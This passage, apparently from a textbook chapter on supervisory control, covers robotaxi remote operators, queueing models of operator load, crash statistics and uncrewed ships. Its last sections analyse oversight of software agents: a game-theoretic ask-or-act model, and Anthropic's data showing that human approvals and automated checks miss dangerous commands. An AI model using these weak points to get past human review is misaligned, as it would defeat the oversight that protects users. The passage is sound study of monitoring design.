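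But the machine can operate without a person only if it can detect its own limits and reach a safe state. A car can usually stop, even if stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, whereas an airliner over the Atlantic has to keep flying. An autopilot might have held the A330's attitude and thrust steady until the speed readings returned, but only if its designers had foreseen that failure. Removing the legal duty without giving the machine these abilities would leave nobody in control.

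### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), examines what happens to operators after such accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for an accident they had only limited control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

Her main cases include Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At Three Mile Island, a valve was stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light that showed only that the control system had ordered it to close. In both cases, public accounts emphasised human error, though much of the control lay with people who had designed the equipment, training and displays years earlier.

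The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash resembles this pattern. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, had described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had failed to guard against it.

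There are still good reasons to hold operators responsible. The Tempe operator's job was to watch the road, and she could have put her phone away. Not doing so was a choice, unlike a lapse after half an hour of trying to pay attention, which nobody can reliably avoid. The threat of punishment can also deter such choices. If every failure were blamed on "the system", people might take less care, and victims might have nobody to hold accountable.

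Blaming an operator also need not excuse the company. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and also criticised Uber for the design and supervision that made it dangerous. Only Uber could have changed the braking rule, added an alert or put a second person in the car. Flemisch's condition from the previous section, that responsibility should match ability and authority, suggests dividing the blame by what each party could have done and when. The Xiaomi driver could do little in the few seconds after the warning. Whether she was at fault before then depends mostly on how well she was watching the road and whether she could have seen the diversion, which the public record does not show.

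## One operator supervising many machines from a distance

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who could take over. When it meets something it can't interpret, such as a street that the police have half closed, it contacts a remote operator, who looks at its camera images and helps. This is supervisory control, with one operator supervising many cars from a distance. The distance delays every message, and because the cars share operators, a car may have to wait until one is free.

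### Remote driving and remote advice

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a radio link. The link's delay enters the fast loop, where it can cause the instability described earlier. Suppose the video takes 0.15 s to reach the operator and each command takes 0.15 s to return. (As before, numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is named.) In those 0.3 s, the car travels 4.2 m at 50 km/h and 1.3 m at 16 km/h, in addition to the distance it travels while the operator reacts.

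In remote advice, the car keeps steering and braking by itself, and the person answers a question or suggests a path. A slow link makes the car wait longer for a reply, but it doesn't delay braking for a pedestrian. The car can also reject the advice.

In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies answered questions about their remote staff from the US senator Edward Markey. These are five of the replies, with delays measured in one direction:

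| Company | What remote staff may do | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres or approve the car's own proposals | 100 to 140 ms |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | Not in the letter |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Not given |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it | Not given |

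Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla uses this to move a car out of an awkward position without sending someone to the site. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when it replied.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, criticises them for setting their own limits on delay. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. The difference between 150 and 250 ms probably matters little for advice. Waymo's letter says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", and a person presumably spends most of that time looking and deciding. A cyclist can enter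 the suggested path within those seconds, so the car has to check the path again before following it.

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of a case the NTSB investigated, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is much harder for it to check a remote assistant's answer to a question that those sensors and its software could not settle.

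### How many machines one person can serve

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can supervise the fan-out. The simplest estimate uses the neglect time, for which a machine can work without help, and the interaction time, which the operator then spends on it:

number of machines = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

If each machine works for 180 s and then needs 20 s of help, the fan-out is 200/20 = 10. The operator helps each machine in turn and returns to the first exactly when it needs help again.

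Ten is too many in practice, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. When three machines ask at once, the third has to wait for the other two, and an operator who is busy all the time can never catch up. A simple queue shows how much this matters. Let λ be the number of requests per second and μ the number that the operator can handle per second. The average delay per request, from asking to the end of the help, is

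W = 1/(μ − λ).

Eight machines that each ask for help once every 200 s produce λ = 8/200 = 0.04 requests per second, and the operator can handle μ = 1/20 = 0.05 per second. Each request then takes W = 1/(μ − λ) = 1/0.01 = 100 s on average, 80 s of waiting and 20 s of help, even though the operator is busy only 80% of the time.

The formula assumes that one operator handles requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive randomly and independently, at a constant average rate, and the time each one takes is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 s. The constant rate is pessimistic because a machine that is already waiting can't make another request. The last column of this table corrects for that.

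| Machines | Average delay at a constant rate | Average delay if waiting machines make no new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 s | 30 s |
| 8 | 100 s | 45 s |
| 9 | 200 s | 52 s |
| 10 | Grows without limit | 60 s |

Even with the correction, ten machines each stand idle for 60 of every 240 seconds, so on average only seven and a half are working, compared with the nine predicted by the fan-out formula. Whether a minute's delay is acceptable depends on where the machine waits, since a taxi can wait at the kerb but would block traffic in a junction.

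If ten operators serve 80 machines as a pool, each still has eight machines on average, but the average wait before help begins falls from 80 s to about 4 s (again at a constant rate), because a request waits only when all ten are busy. Waymo pools its staff this way, and after each request an agent takes the next one from any car.

A pool of operators works only as long as the requests are independent. Suppose a power cut switches off the traffic lights across a city and all 80 machines ask for help within the same few seconds. The ten operators need 160 s to answer them all, and waiting cars may block the others. A company that staffs for average demand will have too few operators when this happens.

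### Staffing and requests at taxi companies

In *Advice, not control*, Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) gives 40 vehicles per operator for the Chinese company WeRide in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and 20 for its competitor Pony AI. WeRide's figure for Saudi Arabia was only three vehicles per operator. These ratios count whole fleets, including cars that may be parked or charging, and the companies may define an operator differently.

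Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help, and all seven refused to tell the senator. Missy Cummings, a professor of engineering at George Mason University, thinks they keep the figures secret because disclosure would reveal how limited the cars are, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. In its letter, Waymo calls the figures trade secrets and argues that the raw number of requests would mislead, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. Waymo also reports that requests per mile have fallen.

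Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on the staff time each ride receives. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, during which the fleet gives more than 400,000 rides and drives more than four million miles. That is at most 106 seconds per ride, or just under 11 seconds per mile. Agents spend some of their time waiting for requests, so the real figure must be lower, but it could be 5 seconds per ride or 80. Waymo could answer its critics by publishing how many requests an agent answers and how often the car could not have continued alone.

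### Crash rates

Waymo's taxis provide by far the most evidence on how driverless taxis perform in city traffic. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published an independent comparison of these taxis with human drivers in the same cities, covering about 50 million driverless miles.

The comparison with human drivers was difficult because companies have to report minor scrapes that a private driver would not. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that IIHS researchers reviewed 736 reported incidents involving several companies from 2021 to 2024 and estimated that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Within that 22%, 64 incidents involved a Waymo car without a human driver. The researchers could not calculate a meaningful crash rate for any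 other company, because only Waymo had supplied its mileage.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes, so its true rate could be from about 1.0 to 1.6 because of chance. If the researchers classified the incidents correctly, the reduction is probably between 60% and 76%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

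Waymo's own figures cover more driving and are more favourable. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the company counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries than a human benchmark over 271 million miles to the end of June 2026. Critics object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the difference may come from new sensors and automatic braking. A comparison with people driving cars with the same equipment would be a stricter test, particularly of whether a human still adds anything.

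Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year over roughly three trillion miles. At that rate, 271 million miles of average driving would result in fewer than four deaths. Waymo also drives mostly in cities, where the usual death rate may be different.

Still, the record is good evidence that a car can handle the fast loop in ordinary city traffic with no human steering, braking or watching the road, and crash less often than human drivers do. A remote agent who answers a few seconds after a request can hardly be why the cars avoid collisions. The record therefore counts against the claim that an open environment always requires a human in the running loop.

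But the crash rates describe cars that have remote staff, and no company has published how the same cars perform without them. They might crash no more often but get stuck far more, and a stopped car can also be dangerous. The rates also apply only to the roads that Waymo has chosen. In May 2026, it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle roadworks, as the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026) reports, although federal data showed no incidents related to freeway roadworks in Phoenix. People who were not supervising any particular car made that decision to reduce the variety of the environment.

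### Uncrewed ships

Operators of uncrewed ships divide the work in a similar way. MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* gives the marine survey company Ocean Infinity's own account of its practice. In its coastal surveillance work, a small team on shore oversees several vessels at once and intervenes when necessary.

A taxi company can send somebody to a stranded car within minutes or hours. Reaching a vessel at sea may take much longer, so Ocean Infinity has to plan in advance how it will recover from each failure. A ship also can't stop at the roadside as a car can. If it loses its engine in a current, it keeps drifting, and its minimum risk manoeuvre may require working propulsion. Removing the crew therefore makes both the communication link and the machine's own fallback more important.

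### The ask-or-act game

People now supervise some software in the same way. A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its user can approve each action, interrupt the agent, or let it decide when to ask. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) analyse the last arrangement mathematically.

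In Overman and Bayati's game, an existing agent proposes an action at every step, without being retrained. A control layer added to the agent chooses whether to act ("play") or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The proposed action goes ahead unless the layer asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can change or stop it. Overman and Bayati allow no other override because they want to model situations in which forcing an intervention would be impossible or too costly.

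Their main result needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that one shared function Φ records the effect of every change of strategy. If either party changes strategy while the other does not, that party's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. The values for agent and human can then be written as

V_agent = Φ + U_agent and V_human = Φ + U_human,

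where the agent's own strategy has no effect on U_agent and the human's own strategy has none on U_human. The second is the "ask-burden" assumption, that U_human does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking. In other words, the human gains nothing extra from being asked.

Suppose the agent stops asking in some situation and gains 3 units as a result. U_agent has not changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. Since U_human has not fallen, the human also gains at least 3. Giving the agent more autonomy therefore can't harm the human if it benefits the agent. If the second assumption fails, for instance because the human needs the questions to keep track of the work, U_human might fall by 5, and the human would lose 2 overall.

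A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving agent and human the same reward. Overman and Bayati subtract a large penalty for an unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing (50, 0.1 and 0.1 in one experiment). With these values, if oversight always prevents the unsafe action, a single question raises the expected reward whenever the risk of that action exceeds (0.1 + 0.1)/50 = 0.4%.

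They also prove that, if any safe combination of strategies exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither party can make it cheaper by itself without making it unsafe. But the proof does not guarantee that agent and human will find it. Take an action with a 10% risk and the same costs:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

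The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. But if the human always trusts the agent, asking only lowers the payoff, and if the agent never asks, overseeing only lowers it too. It is therefore also an equilibrium for the agent to act without asking and the human to trust it, however large the penalty. The main result still holds there, since both gain 0.1 when the agent stops asking a human who never oversees. That result guarantees that their interests agree, but not that the outcome is safe.

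In the experiments, the two parties found the safe equilibrium. The first experiment used a simulated grid in which the agent had learned a route before the researchers put lava across it. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way, so it chose at random among the safe moves. After training, the agent never entered the lava, and the two intervened in about 28% of steps.

The second experiment used 144 tasks involving tools such as email and payment services, with 30 held back for testing. One task was to give guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. On average, the agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. However, a language model also played the human, and the task descriptions specified that asking and overseeing together would lead to a safe outcome. Overman and Bayati name a test with real people as important future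 work. Real people may tire of questions or approve an action without reading it.

### How people supervise software agents

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

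Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use an agent in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the loss of vigilance in people who monitor industrial plants. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

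In the published counts, the automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected six of the 116 that the check missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the commands that the check missed.

Testers with nothing of their own at stake may be less careful than programmers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. These objections are unlikely to reverse such a large gap, though. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

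People look more closely at larger decisions. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often reject it because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they have evidently read it.

Experienced users also skip approvals more often than new users, but interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, much like a supervisor on the loop. The higher interruption rate could also mean that they give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

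The agent also stopped to ask users for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it did so more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, the most common reason, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Anthropic's own model classified the data, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying conversations.

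### Where the comparison with physical machines breaks down

The queue formula applies to software agents as well as to taxis, and one person can start many agents at once. Half of Claude Code's turns last no more than about 45 seconds. If a turn takes 45 seconds and reading the result takes 15, the fan-out is four, meaning one person can keep four agents busy. Longer turns increase the neglect time, but they also produce more work to check, so the interaction time may also increase.

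Much of the control theory does not carry over, however, because a software agent has no fixed plant. An engineer can measure a car's brakes and calculate where it will stop, but the effect of a computer command depends on files, permissions and other programs that may have changed. The same command to upload code is routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public, so Anthropic added a check of the destination. No equation of motion covers all such cases, so nobody can calculate a safe set for the agent as they can for a robot near a wall.

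Small changes in a software command can also have very large effects. For example, changing one character in the file path of a delete command can delete a different folder. A safety filter for a robot can make small corrections, because a slightly slower robot does nearly the same thing, but a filter for software mostly has to block a command or let it pass. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands authority back to the user by going back to asking for approval.

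Feedback helps only if a later action can correct an earlier one. A car that drifts 10 cm can steer back, but an agent cannot take back an email it has sent. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its agents' actions are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions has about a 55% chance of taking at least one that is irreversible, if irreversible actions are spread evenly. Interrupting the agent afterwards does not undo such an action, so a person or another system has to check it beforehand. For the other 99.2%, a user who watches and corrects mistakes may be enough.

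Physical accidents can't be undone either, but a car usually approaches an obstacle over several seconds, and its safety margin shrinks measurably as it does. A deletion may come without any such warning. Stopping is also a less reliable fallback for an agent than for a car. A car that has stopped at the roadside is usually safer than one that keeps driving when its system can't interpret the situation, whereas an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave some records in the old place, some in the new one and some in neither.
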